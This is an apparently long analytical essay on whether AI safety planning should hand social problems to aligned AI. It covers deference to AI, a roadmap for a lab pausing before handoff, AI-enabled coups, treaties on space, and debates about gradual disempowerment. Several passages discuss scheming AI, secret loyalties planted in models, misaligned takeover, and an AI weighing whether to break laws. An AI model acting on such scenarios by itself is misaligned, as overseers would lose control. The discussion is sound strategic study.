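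People could make up for some of the AI systems' weaknesses at first. If the systems were good at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until later systems were good enough to take over. This wouldn't work for long, because the systems would be waiting for people most of the time.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know how it works or how easy it is to enter. No experiment supports the idea. Davidson's argument that partly aligned AI would fix itself also depends on a good starting point.

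Discussing a similar proposal, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Training rewards the AI for answers that its graders like, so if the graders are wrong about something, the AI learns to make the same mistake or to exploit it.

The defender of that proposal answered that people only have to get the first step right. Suppose they can train an AI that does three months of a good researcher's work and is really trying to do it well. A team of such systems could train and check one that does six months of work, which could help produce one that does a year's, and so on. Each system would only have to judge one slightly more capable than itself. Small errors could still build up, but the systems would be looking out for them. Critics replied that many short efforts don't add up to one long one, and that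 the first system may already be scheming.

Greenblatt's own approach to the first step is to rule out scheming by other means and then rely on testing how the systems behave. The tests would have to show that the systems do well on work that nobody can check, and at a scale too large to rehearse. Some of the work, such as building a smarter AI, is also too dangerous to try out. Greenblatt expects to learn a fair amount from testing, but not enough for high confidence. He thinks it would be much easier with a few years to prepare, but probably "a huge mess" with a few months.

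If a basin exists, the first systems' flaws are less serious, but its existence doesn't show whether those systems started inside it.

### The cost of staying in the basin

Staying in the basin takes work, and a company in a race has to take that work from somewhere. Greenblatt calls the cost the *deference-goodness tax*. It compares two amounts of research effort, both of which include computing power:

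tax = effort needed to keep AI at a given level of ability in the basin ÷ effort needed to reach that level of ability

If the tax is 100%, the company puts as much effort into keeping its systems trustworthy as into making them more capable. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as AI improves. It could also be ten times the effort spent on capabilities. The company would then put only one-eleventh of its research into making AI more capable, and a rival with the same resources that skipped the work on trustworthiness could put in eleven times as much.

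This burden is different from the alignment tax in Greenblatt's argument about AI advisers, where Greenblatt assumed that researchers had already solved single-single alignment. Here the AI systems have to keep solving it for each new generation while their rivals catch up.

Greenblatt measures what the AI systems would need to get safely through an intelligence explosion as a head start over rivals. If they needed three months but their company was only one month ahead, they would have to gain another two months along the way, perhaps by negotiating with other countries, persuading governments to regulate, or giving rivals better methods for aligning their own AI. They wouldn't need the full three months at the start, as long as they always gained more time before their lead ran out.

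He expects the tax to fall eventually because work on keeping AI trustworthy depends more on thinking, and less on huge experiments, than work on making it more capable. As AI makes thinking more abundant relative to computing power, work on trustworthiness should benefit more. But the tax might be high at the beginning, when the systems are weakest and the company's lead matters most, and he accepts that alignment might keep lagging behind capabilities whatever anyone does.

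### The odds of success

Greenblatt gives the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and a small or moderate lead of about a month. He puts a question mark after the number and does not derive it from a model.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen give a gloomier assessment in the alignment roadmap they wrote to accompany the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap is for "Plan C", a world without such an agreement, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, such as slowing down for several months. They call the roadmap a very rough draft and write that the most likely result of following the plan is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

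The plan has four phases. The company is already in the first, preparation, which lasts until AI makes labour in AI research about three times as productive. In the second, it keeps building more capable systems while getting as much safety work as it can from the ones it has. By then the systems may be capable enough for scheming to be a serious danger.

The third phase is a pause, which begins when AI reaches the handoff threshold, the lowest level of general ability at which a handoff could work if the systems were also aligned well enough and the company had improved a few particular skills. The threshold is only about ability, so a system can cross it and still be unfit to take over. During the pause, the company stops making its systems generally more capable and tries to make them trustworthy. It waits until this point because more capable systems get more safety work done in each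 month of the pause, but waiting longer would make the systems more dangerous. A company with an unusually long lead could add an earlier pause.

After the handoff, the people at the company no longer need a strategy of their own. The AI systems might find a way to align AI that takes few extra resources and give it to everyone, keep the company ahead of all its competitors, or get governments to regulate those competitors. If alignment still takes a lot of resources, giving the method away won't be enough, because a competitor that is racing hard won't use it.

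The two assessments are compatible because Greenblatt's 90% applies only after the hardest part is over. It assumes that the AI systems aren't scheming and that they start out good enough to defer to, whereas the roadmap also has to cover reaching that point. If, for illustration, the chance of a good start were 40%, a 90% chance of success afterwards would give 36% overall, plus any chance of recovering from a bad start. Under Plan C, the company may also go ahead despite knowing that the danger is substantial, because waiting for a less careful competitor to catch up looks worse.

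A company's lead also has to cover both the time needed to make sure of a good start and the time given to the AI systems. A company six months ahead could pause for five months and leave its AI systems the one month in Greenblatt's example. A company one month ahead, which still falls within Plan C, would have to give the systems the whole month and would have no time to make sure of a good start. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than their plan recommends. They think companies will probably not hand over deliberately, but will keep building more capable systems until people are too slow to follow what is going on.

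More time would help with some of this. One of the writers of *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks people should mostly be handing off to AI by the end of that scenario too, but concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The hope is that many people would make progress during years of access to AI of roughly human ability, before anything more powerful arrived, whereas a company following the roadmap would have months.

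### What humans would keep

Greenblatt wants AI systems to deal with the dangers of powerful AI, and perhaps other serious risks that arise at the same time, while keeping as many options open as they can. They would gather influence and resources in order to hand them back, and humans would still decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the resources of space. The systems would accept correction and shutdown from some group of people, or from an institution that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government.

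So most of the social problems come back as well. If the handoff goes as Greenblatt hopes, AI systems get the world through the intelligence explosion and stay under human authority, but no one has passed the law that guarantees every citizen a share of the income from AI. The legislature that didn't want the law before the handoff can reconsider it afterwards, with much better advice. If the systems answer to a company's board or to a president instead, citizens will have to persuade the board or the president. Greenblatt's plan is meant to make sure that some humans can still choose. It is a safety plan, and it would be unfair to blame it for not redistributing anything, but people who defer social problems often expect more from the handoff.

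It may also be difficult to separate the long-run decisions from the urgent ones. Greenblatt notes that the systems would face choices that depend heavily on values, such as how persuasive to be when lobbying a government, or whether to break a law if doing so would greatly reduce the risk of takeover. He also expects they would roughly need to stay ahead of rivals in industry and military strength. A country that came out of this period with AI-run factories and an AI-run army would have settled much about who holds wealth and power, even if nobody had meant to decide how to govern the Earth.

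Critics of what they call "handoverism" have in mind a more complete surrender than Greenblatt's plan, in which the AI is supposed to give control back. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company and who saw no other future than permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. This person didn't prefer that outcome but thought it was better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had the impression that many people there considered it one of the better outcomes.

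Several prominent people at AI companies have publicly rejected handoverism. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has disputed accusations that he wants to surrender human free will to AI. But in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people who reject it have no workable plan to replace it, and that the only better alternative is not to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz's best example is the AI researcher Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. Preventing this would require limiting how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement such a limit.

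## The case that some problems cannot wait

Even a successful handoff would come too late for some problems. By the time trustworthy AI was ready, a small group might already control the government, or a treaty might have settled who may claim the resources of space. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that deferring a problem often makes sense. But they argue that not every problem will still be solvable when aligned superintelligence arrives, and they describe the conditions under which waiting fails.

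### What can wait

Their example of work that can wait, searching for new drugs by hand, covers only part of what it takes to get a drug to patients. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, MacAskill pointed out that AI might invent thousands of excellent drugs, but people would still have to test them in human trials and get them past regulators. An hour spent looking for molecules today will matter little once AI can do the searching, but an hour spent making trials quicker may still matter, because faster thinking doesn't make patients' bodies respond sooner. Before deferring a problem, it therefore helps to ask which parts of the work AI will make much easier.

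### Seizing power with AI's help

Leaving a problem to aligned AI fails most obviously when the damage comes before aligned AI can help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. If AI could replace soldiers and civil servants, they would not need to win anyone over.

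A plotter could do this in several ways. A leader might have AI systems built to be loyal to him rather than to his office. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a few officials might keep for themselves an AI better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of an AI-assisted coup to arrive before the danger of AI takeover. A president who wants to stay in office illegally already has an army, a police force and a party, so AI would not have to be as capable to help him as it would to take over on its own. If the coup succeeds, more capable AI developed later cannot restore the balance of power, because the plotters will control that too.

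AI that could plan a coup could probably also speed up AI research, and superintelligence might follow within months. But a coup can take less time than that, and a short interval would help only if the superintelligence arrived first and was controlled by someone other than the plotters. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to monitor it, so an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. If that is right, people who care only about AI takeover also have a reason to work on preventing coups early.

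The precautions Davidson and colleagues recommend have to be in place before a coup begins. AI companies would enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several outside parties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, because an army that runs all its drones on one company's software can't switch suppliers during a coup.

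### Precedents, appointments and treaties

Other problems can only be solved well before they arrive. For example, countries are now settling norms and laws for autonomous weapons, and their decisions could affect how many armed drones they build a decade from now.

Some solutions take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would greatly speed up founding an institution or negotiating a treaty. Political terms last for years, chief executives usually stay about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or more. Whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may therefore still be in charge when it ends. They will also rely largely on what they already know, since a minister can't study the moral status of AI systems in the week before a vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should work now to get responsible leaders into these posts.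 That work is much more partisan than alignment research, because people disagree about which leaders are responsible.

Institutions may not be able to speed up in an emergency as much as a deferrer might hope. The host of 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill whether the US Congress could sit around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill thought this might add some hours of work, but not nearly enough, and agreed that getting Congress to adopt the schedule would probably take too long.

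### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

One of these conditions concerns bargains that people will make only while they don't know who will end up with the most power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think each country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

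Whether a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world to a 20% chance of owning all of it depends on how much it values each additional slice. Suppose owning a share *x* of the world is worth √*x*, so that the first slices are worth more than the later ones. The guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. Even a guaranteed 4% would be worth as much as the gamble, since √0.04 is also 0.20. If a share is simply worth *x*, however, the guarantee and the gamble are both worth 0.20, and the country has no reason to prefer the guarantee.

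The same arithmetic shows how the opportunity for a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China has a 20% chance. With square-root values, the United States would accept any guaranteed share above 64%, and China any share above 4%, which leaves 32% of the world to bargain over. If the American chance rises to 95%, less than 10% is left, and at 99% only about 2%. When the winner is certain, nothing is left, because the winner would get nothing in return for sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the incentive to share as ending once someone has built superintelligence. On these assumptions, most of that incentive would disappear earlier, as one side pulled ahead.

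Square-root values are a mild assumption for ordinary people. Economists measure dislike of risk with an index that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average outcome and 0.5 for someone with square-root values. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the index is usually above 1, and cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that put it at 1.4. In the standard formula, someone with an index above 1 would turn down any gamble that might leave them with nothing. But these figures describe how people feel about money. A government that wants its ideology to prevail everywhere may care about the last fifth of the world as much as the first, and one that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival may care about the last fifth more.

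Such a government might still agree if racing made the prize smaller. Rivals may sabotage each other, or cut corners on safety and lose control of their AI. Suppose the race had a 10% chance of leaving nothing for either side, and a country had a 20% chance of winning otherwise. Racing would then be worth 18% of the prize even to a country indifferent to risk, so a guaranteed 20% share would be better. The gain is much smaller than before, though, and it depends on both governments believing that the race is dangerous.

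Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made an earlier version of this argument. According to the reading notes *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom thought it would be good to start international collaboration before anyone knew who would benefit most, but hard because few people would yet see that the project was important. By the time governments care enough to negotiate, they may have a good idea of who is winning.

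The term *veil of ignorance* comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that the most just rules for a society are the ones people would choose before knowing their own place in it. *The singularity is a veil of ignorance* applies this idea to people who can't tell what AI will do to their jobs and incomes, and whose self-interest is therefore unusually close to the common good. The likeness is only partial, because although a translator and a founder of an AI company are both uncertain about the future, the founder has much better reason to expect to be rich.

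This conflicts with another piece of common advice, to make no lasting agreements until people have had time to think. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that waiting would rule out some deals that would benefit everyone, because those deals depend on nobody knowing who will win, and people will have found that out by the time they are wiser.

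### Whether anyone would keep the promise

A country with superintelligence might break its promises. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* considers a deal in which China lets the United States build superintelligence alone, in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of its sovereignty. A deal like this, which ends the race, needs a more reliable promise than one that lets both countries keep racing. With the square-root values above, a country giving up a 20% chance of winning for a promised 20% share should accept only if it thinks the promise is more than 45% likely to be kept. If it could stay in the race, and meant to share the benefits as agreed if it won, about 31% would be enough.

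Inspectors could check whether China had stopped racing by tracking its computer chips and AI researchers, but they couldn't check whether the United States would share its winnings several years later. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan might have some leverage over the winner at first, because the chip supply depends on them, but the winner could eventually build its own factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI could help. Jointly designed AI systems could enforce the deal only if the two governments could align them, and verify that they had done so, before either side won. People who want to solve alignment first have a good point here, because the deal depends partly on their work.

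Companies can make similar promises. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies bind themselves to donate a meaningful part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. It suggests a rough threshold of 1% of the world's economic output, which would now be more than a trillion dollars a year. A company unlikely ever to earn that much gives up very little by promising, and might gain the goodwill of employees, customers and governments. The paper argues that American company law allows directors to make the promise, partly because its expected cost is so low.

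Both arguments get weaker as the windfall gets more likely. A board that waited until its company was about to earn a trillion dollars would be giving away money the company expected to receive, and its shareholders would have a stronger case against it.

Enforcement is also a problem. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who recommends getting an experienced barrister's opinion, warns that English courts might not award adequate damages if a company broke its promise. The contract could specify how to calculate damages, but a court might strike out that clause as a disguised penalty. A company with a trillion dollars in profits could also afford a long court case.

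### Changing the help that arrives later

Early work can also bring AI help sooner. People can collect good data in a particular field, work out precise questions for AI to answer, or remove rules that would keep officials from using AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that gaining even a few months could be enormously useful during an intelligence explosion. In some cases, AI able to help with a problem might then arrive before the problem does.

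They also want people to influence what AI advisers are like. An adviser could help a politician get ahead at everyone else's expense or refuse to, and it could flatter the people it works for or challenge them. Developers already write specifications for how their systems should behave, and the standards they set now might carry over to superintelligent advisers. They can easily foresee some of the hard cases. If a developer tells an AI both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders, it also has to decide how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it, which could affect whether the AI would help with a coup.

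It is still an open question whether superintelligent advice will go only to the heads of AI companies, to influential people in one country, or to almost everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access because a small group is hard to hold to account when nobody else has advice as good as theirs. They make an exception for dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons.

Greenblatt's argument that people wouldn't knowingly give up power depends on their having honest AI advisers. Early work on the character and distribution of those advisers would help meet that condition, so someone who plans to defer everything else has good reason to want that work done.

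### What early work is worth

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't offer a formula for choosing between early work and alignment work, but their argument suggests a simple one:

value of early work = chance of no AI takeover × chance that the window closes before help arrives × what early work would save

The first factor is included because a takeover would wipe out the benefits, and the second because AI can do the work later if the window stays open. The third is how much better the future would be, on average, if people acted before the window closed.

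For alignment work, the comparable sum is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible future is worth 100 points and a future without an AI takeover is worth 70 on average, because other things may still go wrong. A funder could spend a sum of money on alignment and reduce the chance of takeover from 20% to 19%, which is worth 0.01 × 70, or 0.7 points. The funder could instead spend the same sum now on preventing a concentration of power. If there is no takeover, which has an 80% chance, there is a 50% chance that waiting for aligned AI to address the problem would be too late, and in that case the early work saves 3 points. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 × 3, or 1.2 points, so the money does more good there than in alignment.

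| Invented case | Chance of no takeover | Chance the window closes | Points saved | Value of early work | Value of alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Takeover twice as likely | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Window probably stays open | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Early work a tenth as useful | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 |

Early work still ranks ahead of alignment work if the chance of takeover doubles. That chance would have to pass about 53% to reverse the ranking, assuming the effect of alignment work stayed the same. The ranking is much more sensitive to the chance that the window closes, and reverses if that chance falls to about 29%. Two people who agree exactly about the danger of misaligned AI could therefore still spend the money differently if one of them expects the window to stay open.

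The first factor matters more to people who are very pessimistic about alignment. One critic objected that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes superintelligence can be aligned, which nobody has established. If it can't, early work on everything else is worth almost nothing. But alignment work would then achieve nothing either, so the objection is an argument against building superintelligence.

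The formula also leaves out how the two kinds of work affect each other. If other disasters would ruin most futures that avoid a takeover, preventing a takeover is worth less than 70 points, so work on the other problems makes alignment work more valuable. Work on one problem can also make another worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention proposals to merge all advanced AI development into a single project, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but put more power in fewer hands.

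### Four problems compared

A law giving citizens a share of AI income meets several of the conditions. It would take years to pass and set up, and its supporters have more bargaining power while employers still need workers. Many voters can't yet tell whether AI will make them richer or poorer, but the owners of the leading AI companies have a fair idea of how it will affect them, and they will have more reason to resist the law as time passes.

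Much of the detail could still wait. O'Keefe and colleagues make the amount a company owes depend on its profits relative to the world's output, so nobody has to predict the profits in advance. A law could similarly fix now who is entitled to a share and leave later governments to work out how to collect and pay it. But someone who saw only a 10% chance of the law becoming impossible to pass after the handoff could reasonably give it low priority.

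The case for early work on claims to resources in space rests mostly on precedent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so the first country to build industry in space could come to dominate the others without attacking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that governments would probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Forethought suggests that any new treaty require international agreement before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System or claims resources there. Few governments would contest this requirement now, because they don't expect to launch such a mission.

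The clause would allow time to consult superintelligence about how to settle space, so this early work makes it possible to defer that decision. A country with a large enough lead might ignore the clause. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that other countries would be more likely to step in against a land grab in space if it clearly broke international law, provided they acted while they still could. Proposing the clause takes so little effort that it may be worth doing even if it is unlikely to succeed.

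Digital minds are harder, because an early answer could easily be wrong. If AI systems matter morally, it seems unfair to deny them political representation, but giving each copy a vote would let whichever systems copied themselves fastest decide elections. Yet if legislators do nothing, digital minds will by default have no legal protection while companies build businesses around them. Forethought suggests laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, and the founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones about nine years later. Nineteen years might be far too long in an intelligence explosion, so a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

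An expiry date would be useless in a deal between the United States and China. If the promise to share lapsed soon after one country won, the loser would get nothing from it.

Nanotechnology meets almost none of the conditions. It will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, when AI is already very good at science, and no obvious opportunity to deal with it is about to disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same of technology for reshaping people's preferences. They would still like a few people to become experts in each, in case either technology affects a more urgent problem.

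### Why early work might be wasted

People who would still rather wait can question how much early work would save. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making AI safer and then learn that another danger was worse, that policy work would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. In the invented example, reducing the value of early work to a tenth would lower it from 1.2 points to 0.12, far below alignment work.

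Ord's example was AI safety itself, where the early work seems to have been useful. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours about attending the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and finding them frustrating because they seemed so remote from anything practical, but now considers them enormously influential. This is one success, chosen in hindsight by someone who hopes to repeat it, and nobody has counted the early research programmes that produced nothing useful.

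Ord was also writing about a more distant danger. In a survey at the time, respondents gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading researchers gave even odds by 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. If superintelligence is only a few years away, people can see the problems more clearly and have fewer chances to do the work later, so the discount should be smaller.

Even in 2014, Ord didn't recommend putting off all work. Some kinds of work could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early rather than later. These include changing a mistaken course, recruiting people, and gaining skills and political influence that would be useful whatever the danger turned out to be. Much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend fits this description, including better-informed officials and more responsible leaders. Ord's argument for waiting counts more heavily against writing a detailed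 code of rights for digital minds.

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* is more pessimistic about research in particular, arguing that some comparable problems in philosophy have seen very little progress in 300 years and that the next ten are unlikely to be much better. One commenter on the essay concluded, as a deferrer would, that alignment remains the most important problem. A commenter on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* thought the problems left after alignment are less like research problems than like getting the right person elected president, with much higher stakes. On that view, another paper about concentration of power might achieve little, while political work might achieve a lot but would have to start before the election.

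Early work can also be undone. A later parliament could repeal the citizens' share, and a country with superintelligence could tear up its treaties. Forethought admits that many of its proposals will probably turn out to be misguided, or even harmful. A bad law on digital minds that is later repealed would mostly be wasted effort. But if the law gave AI systems enough legitimate power to make a takeover easier, there might be nobody left in a position to repeal it, and waiting would have been much better.

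## The case that aligned AI would not fix social problems

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that aligned superintelligence will arrive too late for some problems, but they expect it to help greatly with the rest. Other critics doubt it would help that much. They think society could still go badly wrong even if researchers solved alignment in time, because an aligned system does what its owners want, and its owners may compete with one another or want the wrong things. If so, the second branch of the argument for deferral fails.

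*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an aligned AI will work very effectively towards bad outcomes if the people it answers to have thoughtless or malicious goals. An aligned AI can also harm other people when its user means no harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) placed an AI assistant in computer-generated environments with one user to help and one bystander. In 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, the assistant left the bystander less able to reach the outcomes the bystander wanted. The rate changed greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Designers could therefore prevent some of this harm if they had a reason to care about bystanders. Simulations this simple can't show how often the same thing would happen in an economy.

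Most of the debate about the wider claim took place in online comments, where several authors of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued with Greenblatt and Davidson.

### Whose AI it would be

Greenblatt expects "we" will ask AI advisers whether a new way of running a company or government would disempower everyone, and will choose something else if it would. Kulveit asks who "we" are, since organisations develop and use most AI and will align it with their own interests. Kulveit thinks companies and states serve people much less faithfully than they seem to, and that some could hold on to power for longer than humans do.

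Kulveit thinks that having people in charge of organisations is less reassuring than it sounds. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of the day doing what the organisation needs to survive and grow. The leader gets money, status and some power in return, and mostly doesn't notice the bargain. Kulveit also doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align today's AI systems with individual people.

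He imagines talking to a helpful and honest AI, which politely agrees that society is on the way to disempowerment and that the government needs massive reform. But the AI can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the government's overseers are watching, so it offers mental health advice instead.

If government AI serves the American state as an institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up rubber-stamping the AI's decisions. If it serves the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

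Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. And if the AI did serve the state, it should pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Another commenter pointed out that shareholders know very little about what their companies do, and many chief executives don't understand most of it either, yet companies still serve their shareholders fairly well. This is good evidence that people can benefit from an organisation they don't understand, but it is less reassuring for people who own no shares. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that a system can be well aligned with its shareholders and badly misaligned with other people it affects.

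### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court after a dispute over who could set limits on the use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon had been using a version of Claude under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

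The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic believed that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

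On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it did not trust the company.

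On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the two judges in the majority had worried at the hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November.

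Making Claude better at following instructions would not settle whose instructions it should follow. Thayer (2026) makes a respectable argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objecting that a military can't plan properly if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses of it. Many people would be uneasy about a private company limiting what an elected government may do in war, but many would also be uneasy about a government using AI to watch them, and they had no part in the negotiations.

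The critics can cite the case as an example of how competition can weaken a safeguard, since the department could turn to suppliers without one. But humans ran every organisation involved, and they argued their dispute in court. They were fighting over which humans would have power, which is the kind of trouble Greenblatt expects.

### The law of conservation of wisdom

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is torn between two views. On the optimistic view, people don't want terrible things to happen, so they will ask their AI what is coming and what they can do about it. On the pessimistic view, there is something like a "law of conservation of wisdom", so if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't create any.

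One problem is that a person's goals can conflict. A minister may want both to win the next election and to leave the country safer in twenty years. If a policy helps with one and harms the other, an adviser can influence the choice by emphasizing either effect, and it isn't clear which choice would follow the minister's preferences.

Byrnes therefore objects to an inference he thinks Christiano makes, that if people end up miserable or dead, their AI must have been misaligned. People also want to avoid causing trouble, to keep their religion or politics, and not to think too hard about certain subjects. An AI could satisfy those wishes as well as any AI could, and its user could still end up dead.

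Developers could train the AI to give more weight to the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes thinks this would be good, but the wisdom would then come from the developers. People who aren't yet wise would still decide whether to build and use such an AI. Working out what someone would want on reflection is also a hard philosophical problem. And making people wiser means changing their minds, so they would not fully control an AI designed to do this, and its developers would have to get it right the first time. Byrnes suggests some answers, for example that the people who build the most powerful AI might turn out to be unusually wise, but he isn't sure he believes them.

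Kulveit also worries that an AI that starts with a person's conflicting values and keeps extrapolating from them could reach almost any conclusion, including very bad ones. One commenter replied that people could order the AI not to extrapolate to conclusions in which they are tortured or killed. Kulveit admits that existing AI systems extrapolate human values a good deal, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

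The conservation of wisdom is too strong as a law. Many bad decisions come from ignorance, and an adviser can correct ignorance without changing what anyone wants. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred can learn that the diamond is in the other box without becoming wiser. Byrnes's point holds better for people who would rather not know the facts.

Even then, aligned AI's advice could help without everyone listening to it. Christiano had considered what happens if people care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI does. If the AI started with 1% of the world's resources and spent all of them on gaining influence over the future, while humans spent only a tenth of theirs, it would end up with roughly 10% of that influence instead of 1%. That would be a serious but one-time loss. Another commenter applied this reasoning to advice, arguing that if only 1% of people listened to good AI advisers,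 human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but wouldn't disappear, and those who listened could help the others.

### When half of them listen

Byrnes answered that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone chooses well. Suppose companies are racing to cut back their oversight of AI. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop the race, but the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race will continue. Similarly, if half of US officials had asked an AI early in the COVID pandemic how to avoid outlawing tests for the virus, while the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassing themselves, testing might well have stayed illegal.

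Christiano expects companies with aligned AI to notice that things are going wrong for humans and to coordinate. Byrnes thinks this works only if practically all the shareholders put the truth and the long term ahead of comfortable beliefs, or practically all the AI chief executives overrule shareholders who don't. Shulman replied to Critch that a few governments could restrain everyone else. Agreement would then be easier to reach, although a deal between two great powers still fails if either refuses.

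David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. He is mainly uncertain about how hard it will be for people to coordinate. If coordination is easy, things may be fine, but if it is hard, people could end up with a bad outcome that their advisers had accurately warned them about. Competition also happens at many levels, so a truce between companies might not stop a race between their countries.

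Even a deal that benefits everyone can fail because the parties can't agree on how to divide the gains. In the earlier example, the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and China has a 20% chance. Both countries would prefer any guaranteed American share between 64% and 96% to racing. But the United States would want a share near 96%, China would want one near 64%, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which share they should choose.

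Duvenaud also describes how a government might fail to agree on the goals of a slightly superhuman AI that it uses for its own work. In this scenario, some officials want the AI's constitution to put world peace first and others want it to favour domestic interests, so the constitution becomes a muddle of both. The government never manages to arrange international cooperation. Meanwhile, factions compete to edit the constitution, until the AI is mostly working for the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised.

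Greenblatt agrees that it could be an existential problem if infighting led people to align AI with a target that badly conflicts with humanity's interests. But he doubts that ordinary races to the bottom would take control away from people who have capable AI representatives, even if the races destroyed most of the natural world. He is sceptical that anyone would boil the oceans for faster growth, which he guesses would gain them much less than a year.

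### Companies that stop to ask

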